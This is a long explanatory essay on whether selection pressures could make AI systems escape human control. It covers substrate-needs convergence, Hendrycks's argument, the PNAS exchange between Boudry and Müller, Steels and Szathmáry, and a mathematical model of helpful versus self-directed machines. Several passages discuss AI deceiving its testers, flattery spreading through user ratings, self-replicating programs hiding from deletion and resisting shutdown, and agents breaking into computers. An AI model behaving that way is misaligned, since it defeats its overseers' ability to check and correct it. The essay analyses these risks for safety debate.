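Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that an institution made of such systems could preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. If that is possible and the values are humane, the conclusion of substrate-needs convergence is false.

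Ellen concedes to critics that machines can correct copying errors in bits with high confidence. He replies that the method doesn't carry over to problems such as a hidden flaw in a neural network or a harmful interaction between factories, where it is unclear what counts as an error. In the coolant example, five controllers with the same list of poisons would all wrongly vote that the river was clean.

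*AGI and Lock-in* partly concedes this, because a system has to learn about the world, and new experiences might shift its values even if the original record is perfect. It suggests several safeguards:

- For important decisions, start up a fresh copy that still has the original values.
- Brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer.
- Regularly reset systems that do routine work to a well-tested state.
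- Keep systems away from inputs that make them behave unpredictably.

In the extreme, the institution could halt technological progress, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. Their estimate assumes that engineers have already learned to align AI, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also covers only what the systems value, and the coolant spreads even if every controller's values are perfect.

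### One system policing itself

The argument would still apply to a single worldwide system with no competitors, because it is about competition between the system's parts. A human body is a single organism, but its cells can still multiply into a cancer. Having no rivals would remove one source of pressure, though. A network that uses resources to keep rivers clean can be outgrown by a rival that doesn't, while a network with no competitor can filter its waste without that risk.

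A related objection is that a superintelligence would be better than people at supervising its own parts. The commenter who doubted that small errors must compound also pointed out that people already run many systems with very low failure rates. Designing backups and safety margins takes intelligence, so a more intelligent system should find control easier.

Petillo replies that a more intelligent system has more parts, and that the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, while two thousand form 1,999,000, about four times as many. Engineers address this too, by limiting which parts can affect each other. For example, a fuse box keeps a faulty kettle from burning out the wiring of the whole house. But parts can also interact through air, water and heat, as the coolant does, and a fuse box doesn't prevent those interactions.

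Defenders also cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a panel in flight in 2024, when the same family of aircraft was already under closer scrutiny after two fatal crashes. The incident shows that even careful controllers miss things. But airlines have become much safer over the decades as their aircraft have grown more complicated, so people can sometimes keep control of increasingly complex systems. Neither side has shown whether they could do so with a self-sufficient machine network.

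Some critics suggest that an aligned superintelligence would switch itself off if it found the argument convincing. That would work only if it became convinced while it still cared about people and could still stop all of its parts. Defenders of the argument don't want everyone's lives to depend on both conditions being met.

### Near-universal restraint

Ellen claims that machines would leave the Earth alone only if nearly all of them held back from expanding here. They don't need air or soil, so they could expand on the Moon or among the asteroids instead. But he compares this to saying that an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island, when populations don't make such decisions. Some machines might leave, but those that stayed wouldn't use up resources on the journey and could use everything the others left behind.

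The arithmetic supports him if the machines that remain can grow freely. If 99 per cent leave and the remaining 1 per cent doubles every year, the population on Earth returns to its old size in less than seven years. But the 99 per cent could also stop the others from growing. Most people don't commit burglary, and the police deal with many of those who do. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could, with few resources, watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from building weapons or competing institutions. If enforcement is reliable, restraint need not be nearly universal, so the disagreement is again about whether a superintelligence can police its own parts.

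One critic offered India's cows as an example of lasting restraint, since Hindus have long refrained from eating them. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows and people need nearly the same environment. The second reply is better, because the first fits poorly with the fast timetable he gives for machines.

### How long is eventually?

Ellen's essay *Designing for perpetual control* describes a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps modifying itself in response to the world so that it can keep running. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe for people, and Ellen asks whether it won't eventually end up on an unsafe one. To prevent this, engineers would have to set up the machine so that none of its later states leads to disaster. Ellen compares this task to building a perpetual motion machine, and opens the essay with a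 similar remark by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The comparison with perpetual motion fails in an important respect, because a perpetual motion machine must run without outside energy, as Ellen's footnote says, while a self-sufficient machine network could draw on sunlight for billions of years and use some of that energy to correct its mistakes. A refrigerator also works against a natural tendency, and keeps working as long as it has electricity. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but Ellen cites only "the complex evolutionary dynamics involved" against perpetual control, and whether control can withstand those dynamics is the question in dispute.

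A commenter under the essay objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic should apply to us. It may well, although people need a habitable planet and machines would not.

"Given enough time" also hides an assumption about risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 every year, the total risk is about 10 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the system learns from its mistakes and the yearly risk halves each year, the total risk never reaches 1 in 500. Disaster is therefore inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough.

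Petillo says the arguments he summarises don't rely on infinite time or on periods too long to matter. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He attributes this speed partly to machines' ability to reuse functions people have already built, copy software almost instantly and produce new hardware in days or months. He also says they would strongly affect the environment, because the conditions they need are so different from those on Earth today.

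These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but the figure of 500 does not follow from any of them. In the coolant example, changing how plants copy settings was enough to cut 150 years to ten. With other assumptions, the figure could as easily be 10,000. Critics are right that "eventually" does not mean "soon", and defenders have not yet shown how long it would take.

### Impossible or only difficult

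Landry's thesis has a strong and a weak version. *Substrate Needs Convergence* states the strong version, which is that self-sufficient machinery compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, so the only safe course is not to build self-sufficient machinery. The weak version is that the needs of hardware create a steady pressure towards conditions that harm living things, and that somebody or something would have to keep resisting that pressure.

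The strong version requires a proof that covers every possible design, including ones nobody has thought of. A reader commenting on Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of the fifth premise. A defender replied that the reasoning uses unfamiliar methods and that readers must first spend time on the overall shape of the argument. Other people can't check a proof until they can read it, even if it then takes them years to absorb. *Limits to Control*, a page Ellen last edited in July 2025, describes a field that aims "to discover and verify" limits and impossibility theorems, which is a more modest claim than having a finished proof.

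The weak version of the argument, which claims only that there is selection pressure towards expansion, is much easier to defend. One of Ellen's most persistent critics accepts that the pressure is real and denies only that it will inevitably prevail. For example, a filter that keeps coolant out of the river uses electricity and needs new parts, so a plant saves money by going without one. That saving recurs every year for as long as filtering costs anything, so the rule requiring filters has to be enforced every year too.

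## The dispute over whether AI evolves in Darwin's sense

Landry's argument concerns machines that nobody has built. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that selection could shape AI much sooner, through ordinary competition between the companies and armed forces that use it. His first premise is that competition weakens safety measures, so natural selection may come to determine which AI systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

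A system is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo does this when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a combine harvester is selfish, and so is a lot of other harmless machinery. His alarming conclusion requires a narrower kind of selfishness, in which systems deceive people, gather power and become hard to switch off.

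Hendrycks compares an AI whose instructions include "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. The second has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it could get away with, so its best option for making money is at least as good. Companies that use the second AI do better, and others copy them.

The point about options is correct, but it leaves out the buyer's preferences. A firm that wants an AI accountant may prefer one that cannot commit fraud, because the firm would be liable for it. Having fewer options can therefore be a selling point, but not when somebody else bears the cost or when the fines are smaller than the profits. Hendrycks's argument works best when the costs fall on people other than the buyer.

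Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI has become harder to inspect as it has improved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but nobody could read its reasons in the same way. Hendrycks accepts that developers have some commercial reasons to make AI safe, but he thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He also accepts that the process could be stopped, but only with unprecedented worldwide coordination.

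### A dog, a virus and a language model

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), grant that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but reply that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But people have killed or refused to breed dogs that bit them, and as a result dogs mostly obey people. They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions by showing that AI meets the minimal conditions, then drawing a conclusion that follows only if nobody is choosing which systems multiply.

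To make the difference precise, Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It can be pictured as a chart with several axes, on which every evolving population is a point. The axes include how accurately individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Textbook cases of natural selection sit together in one corner, and other populations lie at various distances from it. Boudry and Friederich add axes for how tangled the lines of descent are and how much intelligent choice goes into the process. On the axes that matter most here, a virus, a dog and a language model compare roughly as follows.

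| | Influenza virus | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Frequent errors | Few errors, but each puppy mixes two parents' genes | Files copy almost perfectly |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation | Random mutation and mixing | Mostly engineers' decisions and further training |
| Source of inherited traits | Usually one parent virus | Two parents | An earlier version, plus methods and data from rivals |
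| Size of each change | Usually small | Usually small | Anything from tiny to a complete redesign |
| What decides which variants multiply | Infection and immunity, with nobody choosing | Mostly breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

The virus is a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. The dog is close to that case on every axis except the last, while the language model differs greatly from it on nearly all of them. Tangled descent matters because it weakens selection between lineages. If one company finds a better training method and its rivals adopt it within months, the method spreads, but the company's own lineage of models gains little advantage over the others.

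A model can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its traits. Hendrycks himself gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft's monopoly kept in wide use until web pages stopped working in it and people left. A chatbot that comes installed on every phone could similarly spread for years whether or not it is good.

A population's position in the space doesn't show how dangerous it is. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred fighting dogs, and that a weapon designed to kill would count as domesticated as long as its designers controlled which versions were copied.

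Boudry and Friederich also answer the objection that competition leaves developers no real choice. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, and nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but the airline example may not carry over to AI. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline because they could die in a crash. They have much less reason to avoid a noisy one, because the noise mostly affects other people, and AI's harms could also fall on people who aren't its customers. Boudry and Friederich do say that safety improves only if customers' preferences, regulation and liability push companies to improve it.

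They also concede that a nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause harm in many ways, and that AI's designers don't understand its workings the way engineers understand a reactor. Finally, they agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced by themselves and competed for many generations, they might well resist being switched off and could be a grave danger.

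### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction in different terms in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, survival in an open environment decides which systems are copied. They think AI is getting close to the ecosystem scenario, but don't claim it has already reached it. They also think animal breeding is a misleading comparison.

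Their main reason is that breeders chose traits that had nothing to do with control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, did not make them better at opening gates. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, contrasts these animals with AI, which developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control cows.

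Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a magazine version, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He points out that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. He is right that skill doesn't bring a wish to escape. But chess skill is useless outside chess, while a system selected for writing software and operating computers acquires the skills it would need to copy itself. Müller and colleagues are writing mainly about ability, and Boudry about motive. A system could have the ability but no motive until somebody gave it one.

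The biologists also warn that trying to delete escaped programs could leave behind those best able to avoid deletion. Suppose a million copies of a program are running loose, and one in 10,000 can hide from the software used to find them. A clean-up that deletes all the others leaves 100 copies, all able to hide. If they double each day, there are a million again within two weeks, and the same clean-up no longer works. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. None of this takes much intelligence. Even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on machines that evolve physically, likewise warned that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially in groups.

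Boudry concedes nearly all of this. He thinks somebody will probably release self-replicating AI at some point, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be very hard to get rid of. For comparison, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

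The comparison with parasites fails for self-sufficient AI, which would not need its hosts. For this reason, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot succeed humanity until they can reproduce completely without human help. Boudry himself mentions an exception among predators, our own ancestors, who drove several large animals to extinction. He expects well-behaved AI to be on our side if a similar contest ever comes.

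### Do competing breeders count as one breeder?

Müller and colleagues also objected that the dog comparison assumes central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and alter the model. Hobbyists, rival firms and criminals then select for different things, which Müller and colleagues said looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

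Boudry answers that breeding was never centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a plan, and nobody would call the result blind evolution. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so they are less likely to produce one dominant type.

This answer has limits, because although different tastes produce variety, competition for the same prize can push breeders the same way. Bulldog breeders decide which dogs mate, and presumably they all like healthy dogs. But judges at dog shows rewarded flat faces, and breeders who wanted to win bred for them until many bulldogs could hardly breathe. A breeder who went back to longer muzzles would have had healthier dogs but fewer prizes.

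AI companies want to build different products, but they compete for the same customers and investors. Suppose ten of them can each earn 10 million dollars by skipping some safety tests, and each company that does so causes 40 million dollars of damage, spread equally over all ten. A company that skips the tests gains 10 million and bears 4 million of the damage it causes, so skipping pays, whatever the others do. If all ten skip them, each earns 10 million and bears 40 million in damage. A single owner of all ten would run the tests. If the damage falls on the public instead, the companies bear none of it and have even less reason to run the tests.

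So competing breeders don't behave like one breeder unless some rule binds them all. Boudry can fairly say that competition among breeders still isn't blind selection and gives no particular reason to expect AI to develop an animal's drive to survive. When Müller and colleagues warned that websites might select AI for holding people's attention, he compared the result to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit. Those harms came from human intentions at every step. But people who want to know whether anyone can steer the machine network will not find the comparison very comforting, because cigarettes killed smokers even though they were domesticated in Boudry's sense.

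He also cites evidence that competition is currently making models better behaved, since newer ones score higher on alignment tests. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how much such tests can reveal, which became one of the main points of dispute in July 2026.

### What breeders can see

That month PNAS published Boudry's commentary, a shorter version of his essay, along with *Reply to Boudry* by the three scientists, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge it only by its behaviour, because they cannot follow what happens inside it. The breeders would therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

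If a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of a million, a developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. A service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Hendrycks compares a model that behaves differently in tests to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes until it was over.

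Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also saw only behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, yet they got obedient dogs without knowing anything about genes. He doesn't deny the risk, and in their earlier paper he and Friederich mention domesticated potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. This example fits both sides' arguments, because the growers lost control of a trait but still controlled reproduction and could stop planting the bad variety. AI developers could recover from an unexpected harmful trait in the same way if they noticed it in time and still held all the copies, but neither condition is certain once a model's weights are public.

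### Whose interest does a lie serve?

Deception would undermine breeding more directly, because breeders would be choosing based on false information. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives AI leverage over people that it could use to gain further abilities, including replication.

Boudry thinks they misuse the word "deception". In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth doesn't understand the false eyes on its wings, but they have helped its genes spread. According to Boudry, fooling people has no effect on a language model's future copies. The model learned from human writing, which is full of liars, and it continues a story about a scheming machine as readily as a love story. He and Friederich had also called one version of the deception argument circular, because an AI must already be selfish to hide its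 selfishness from breeders.

However, Boudry's own test implies that a model's lineage can have an interest in deceiving people. Suppose users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them with falsehoods, and the developer uses those ratings to train the next one. Flattery then becomes more common in later models because it worked, just as false eyes did in moths. Hendrycks describes how this could begin without a hidden motive, because people who reward what they believe is true will sometimes reward an error they share.

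Whether the habit spreads depends on how well developers remove it. Say that it brings a model 20 per cent more descendants, and that retraining removes it from a fraction *r* of them. While the habit is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about

1.2 × (1 − *r*).

The share shrinks if *r* is more than one sixth, so developers could miss most cases and still reduce it. That supports Boudry, who says that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by training it out of the next version. But some models may deceive people only in ways that the tests miss. For those models *r* is zero, and their share would grow from 1 per cent of all models to half in about 25 generations.

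Twenty-five generations would take a long time if each generation were a major release, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that developers would fail to notice for so long. They could pass quickly if programs revised one another daily.

The charge of circularity also seems weaker, because the process needs only accidental variation and an imperfect test. The arithmetic doesn't show that the hidden habit is likely to be anything as dramatic as a wish for power. Boudry admits that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. A person can lose her savings to a machine's false advice even if the machine had nothing to gain.

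### How near is it?

Müller and colleagues support their timetable by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this copying didn't result from evolution. One of Boudry's readers brought up the case in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A feral lineage would need to be able to copy itself and break into computers, but evolution also requires copies that vary, pass on their differences and keep reproducing.

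Boudry's case for a longer wait rests on the history of viruses. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and he answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years. AI has spent its whole existence under human control. (The scientists say he misread them, and that they meant only that people knew the risks beforehand and could have regulated them.)

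The history is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI wouldn't have to discover everything by trial and error. A language model might work out what code it needed to survive, then find it and add it, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich would rightly say that such planned improvement is less Darwinian than random mutation, but it would also be faster. The process becomes less Darwinian as an AI designs more of its own successors, but that doesn't make it any safer.

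A reader of Boudry's first essay offered a better reason not to worry. Feral dogs descend from tame ones, and generations later they still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them. An escaped AI would also start out with whatever docility its developers had given it. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether docile copies were as likely to survive as the others.

### A merger instead of a takeover

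Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition in evolution, in which it replaces people or at least dominates them. He and John Maynard Smith made the term "major transition" famous with a book. Many of the transitions they described joined independent living things into a larger one. In the case of the complex cell, one microbe came to live inside another more than a billion years ago. The inner microbe's descendants, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, have lost most of their genes, and human mitochondria keep only 37. A mitochondrion can't live outside the cell and the cell depends on its mitochondria, so natural selection now acts on the two as a unit.

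The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks something similar could happen to people and AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he proposed that children could inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes if somebody copied the AI's algorithms to the child's device. If some combinations of family and AI then raised more children than others, selection would act on the combinations. Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), arguing that growing mutual dependence could turn people and AI into one evolutionary individual.

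Under Lewontin's conditions, selection can act on combinations of people and AI only if the combinations differ and a child's combination resembles its parents' more than the neighbours'. But if one company updates everyone's assistant every few months, a child's assistant will be much like everybody else's by the time she grows up. Families will still differ in their genes, but there will be hardly any inherited difference in their AI for selection to act on. A family would have to keep its own distinct AI for decades, which is rather unlike how people use software now.

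Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats such conditions more carefully, separating three routes. In the first, AI influences which people have children but doesn't reproduce itself. This would change human evolution but would not by itself create a new individual. Rainey puts today's language models in this category because developers retrain and update them and they persist without having offspring. In the second route, AI lineages reproduce independently and form partnerships with people. These partnerships would need ways to punish or avoid bad partners. In the third, each generation passes AI on to the next as part of how children develop.

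Rainey regards an updated model more as something that has learned than as something that has reproduced, which is a reason to doubt that current models evolve by natural selection at all. Hendrycks says that reproduction isn't necessary and that some resemblance between one version and the next is enough. Both descriptions seem reasonable for a model that one company keeps revising. But when a thousand people download a model and each makes a different version, it is much harder to deny that the model has reproduced.

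"Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people. Rainey's biological precedent is a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, which began as one animal's own cells and now spreads from devil to devil as an independent lineage. He also describes experiments with microbes in which cells that at first exploited a group became the group's means of reproduction. So a lineage that starts inside another can become its parasite or part of it.

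A merger might not be good for the people in it. In a press release distributed by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the researchers note that many past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life but involved a loss of autonomy. They say that the outcome will depend more on societies and institutions than on technology. If so, people have an opportunity to influence the outcome through their institutions, which the microbial ancestors of mitochondria could not do.

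### Who may copy an AI?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry supports a narrower measure from their paper, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, which would leave companies free to copy and sell ordinary models. Central control could stop developers from publishing model weights, which many researchers and small firms rely on, and would give great power to whoever exercised it.

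Neither measure is easy to enforce. Suppose that 10,000 people hold a model capable of replicating itself, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them releases it that year is about 63 per cent. A ban can reduce each person's chance, but central control could also reduce the number of people who hold the model, which is the best argument for it. However, nobody is likely to achieve perfect control, and by the biologists' own reasoning, imperfect control favours the systems that escape it.

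Müller and colleagues defend acting now with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and he blames it for keeping countries from nuclear power while pollution from fossil fuels killed tens of thousands of people. The Rio principle partly avoids this objection because it calls only for cost-effective measures. But the three scientists go further than Rio when they say that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule could justify almost any restriction, because some expert nearly always expects a very bad outcome.

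In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until they can measure it. They propose that regulators check whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist in the copies, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and which outside computers and tools the system can reach. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry. No system could rent computing power for itself, and every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Revocation would work well on computers that check signatures, but criminals presumably wouldn't run that check.

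These rules concern escape and would do little about competition among breeders who remain in full control. At dog shows, a single breeder who breeds healthier bulldogs loses prizes, but a kennel club can change the standard for every breeder at once. A government could similarly require every AI company to run the same safety tests, so that none would lose customers by running them. The rule would have to cover foreign rivals too, or companies at home would again have a reason to skip the tests.

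## A mathematical model of machines that depend on people

Boudry and his critics disagree about whether people will keep choosing which AI systems multiply. Lo and Zhao, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study a weaker kind of influence. In most of their model, people restore systems after breakdowns and can choose which ones to restore, but they don't decide which systems get copied. Lo and Zhao ask whether machines that need people to restore them would come to serve people, as Butler guessed. Their paper is a draft dated 18 November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

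### Helpful and self-directed machines

Each lineage in the model consists of many instances, and an instance is enough computing power to run one copy of an AI model. A generation is one round of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance is either helpful or self-directed. A helpful instance spends part of its income on a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends all of it on copying itself. The trait that a lineage passes on is *f*, the share of its instances that are helpful.

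Helping reduces the number of copies an instance leaves in a normal generation. Occasionally, a shared failure, such as a flaw in the model's weights or a break in the power supply, hits every instance of a lineage at once. Instances then leave copies only if they are restored. People choose which instances to restore with accuracy *s*. If *s* is 0.9, they restore 90 per cent of the helpful instances and 10 per cent of the self-directed ones. If *s* is 0.5, they restore half of each, which is no better than choosing at random. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its instances without people.

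Lineages differ in *f*, and those that grow fastest in the long run crowd out the rest.

Dependence on people doesn't by itself give helpful machines an advantage. If one lineage makes people richer and they build data centres that every lineage can use, its self-directed rivals share the benefit without the burden of helping. Helpfulness can spread only if people favour the lineages that help them.

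### Why the logarithm appears

A lineage that doubles in one generation and shrinks to a tenth in the next ends up at a fifth of its original size. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.1 is 1.05, which wrongly suggests growth. Growth factors multiply across generations, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average of their logarithms correctly shows whether the lineage grows or shrinks over time.

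If a helpful instance leaves x_a copies and a self-directed one leaves x_b, the whole lineage grows by a factor of f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b. Selection favours the *f* that maximises

E[ln(f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b)],

where E means the average over normal generations and failures, weighted by how often each occurs.

*Alignment by Socialization*, a companion paper (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), gives an extreme case. In 80 per cent of generations only the copies that finish their task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent only those that follow a rule of conduct do. A lineage whose copies all pursue the task dies out the first time the rule matters. The fastest-growing lineage diversifies, much as investors do, with 80 per cent of its copies pursuing the task and 20 per cent following the rule, even though this lowers each copy's chance of reproducing from 80 per cent to 68.

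### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not Lo and Zhao's own. They give the copies that each instance leaves.

| | Normal generation (probability 0.9) | Shared failure (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | 1.5 | 1 |
| Self-directed instance | 2 | *r* |

The number *r* is above zero if self-directed instances can repair themselves or if people restore some of them by mistake. For example, *r* is 0.2 if people restore five helpful instances for every self-directed one.

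The average logarithm of growth is

0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(r + (1 − r)f).

A little more helpfulness slows growth in normal generations and softens the blow of a failure. At the best *f*, the two effects are equal:

0.45 / (2 − 0.5f) = 0.1(1 − r) / (r + (1 − r)f).

Solving for *f* gives

f = 0.4 − 0.9r / (1 − r).

The favoured share of helpful behaviour is therefore 0.40 when *r* is 0, and 0.175 when *r* is 0.2. It reaches zero when *r* is 4/13, or about 0.31, and stays at zero for any higher value.

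The first result can be checked with an example of ten generations, one of which has a failure, and an *r* of zero. A lineage with an *f* of 0.4 grows 1.8-fold in each normal generation and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the failure, so it ends at about 79 times its original size. A completely helpful lineage grows only 38-fold. A completely self-directed one reaches 512 times its original size after nine good generations, but the failure leaves it with no instances.

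The result depends on failures hitting the whole lineage at once. If one in ten instances failed independently each generation, a self-directed instance would leave 1.8 copies on average and a helpful one 1.45, so selection would favour no helpfulness. Helpfulness is valuable because it helps a lineage survive a shared disaster. Other protections against such disasters, such as spreading the lineage over independent data centres, make helpfulness less valuable.

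### Two thresholds

When people offer only restoration, Lo and Zhao find that the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1).

Here *p* is the probability of a shared failure, *c* is the fraction of normal copies that an instance gives up by helping, and *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and one if the result is above one. In the worked example, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.25, so the first term is 0.4.

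That first term is also a ceiling, so selection favours little helpfulness when failures are rare, even if people make no mistakes and the machines cannot repair themselves at all. With one failure in a hundred generations instead of one in ten, the ceiling in the example would be 0.04.

Under the formula, helpfulness disappears if people choose too inaccurately or if the machines can repair themselves too well. In the worked example, people's accuracy has to be above about 0.76 even when the machines cannot repair themselves. If people choose perfectly, the machines' own repair capacity has to stay below about 44 per cent of people's. In Lo and Zhao's own example, with failures in 2 per cent of generations and a cost of 10 per cent, that limit is about 20 per cent. The incentive to be helpful can therefore disappear long before machines could do without people.

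Rewards in normal times could keep it alive. Suppose people also give the instances they favour a bonus, worth a fraction *B* of a normal generation's copies. Selection then favours complete helpfulness if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

With an accuracy of 0.9, a bonus of about 0.31 would be enough in the worked example. Customers already pay for AI that is useful to them, so a model with restoration alone may be too pessimistic. But AI that helps customers may harm other people, just as music that a bar's customers enjoy can keep the neighbours awake.

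### Growing out of the need for help

A lineage could spend the money on its own backup systems instead. In the worked example, where people choose perfectly and there is no self-repair, a helpful instance gives up a quarter of its normal copies and gets one surviving copy in a failure. If the same sacrifice would save more than one copy when spent on backup systems, selection favours the backup systems and helpfulness drops to zero. The switch is sudden because selection favours whichever option saves more copies for the same sacrifice, even if the difference is small.

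As the machines multiply, people's help can also become too thinly spread to favour helpfulness. Suppose that people can restore only a fixed number of instances and that they choose perfectly. At first the machines' own capacity is 5 per cent of people's, which gives an *f* of 0.355 in the worked example. If the machines then become ten times as numerous, each gets a tenth as much help from people. The machines' own capacity is now 50 per cent of people's, above the 44 per cent limit, so helpfulness is no longer favoured, even though the machines are no better at repairing themselves.

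Whether the loss of helpfulness lasts depends on whether the machines can keep growing without people. If they can't, failures cut their numbers, each remaining machine gets more help, and helpfulness may return. Dilution doesn't apply to every kind of repair. A technician can replace servers in only one data centre at a time, but one software patch can restore any number of copies.

### Who checks the machines?

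Checking which machines are helpful takes effort, and if everybody benefits from helpful machines, people who don't check benefit without making that effort. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between two inherited types of people, those who check and those who restore machines at random. If the benefits are shared equally, the people who check have fewer descendants and disappear, and the machines' helpfulness disappears with them. If checking brings some private benefit, it can survive, but only if enough people already check, because a few careful people have almost no influence on which machines multiply.

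Free-riding is a problem, but people have dealt with it in many areas without waiting for evolution. Hardly anyone inspects a restaurant's kitchen before eating there, for example, but cities pay inspectors out of taxes, so even diners who never think about hygiene help pay for inspections. An agency that inspected AI systems could work the same way, although budget cuts or pressure from the companies it inspected could still weaken it.

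The paper applies a similar calculation to people's ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability takes resources every day but helps only when AI fails, so selection favours less of it as failures become rarer. The same ability gives people the power to restrict machines, so reliable AI could weaken people's control even if it never did anything hostile.

### Enough helpfulness for people to survive

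Selection leads to the level of helpfulness that is best for the machines' growth, but people may need more. In the model, helpful instances speed up human population growth and self-directed ones slow it down, and both effects become stronger as the number of machines per person rises. If a helpful instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and machines are so numerous that their effects far outweigh natural human population growth, people need slightly more than a third of instances to be helpful. An *f* of 0.4 would therefore be enough, while 0.175 would be too low.

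When *f* is too low, the effect on people depends on whether the machines can restore themselves. In the worked example, *f* is 0.175 whenever *r* is 0.2, regardless of why *r* has that value. If *r* is 0.2 because the machines repair themselves, they can keep multiplying while the human population falls towards zero.

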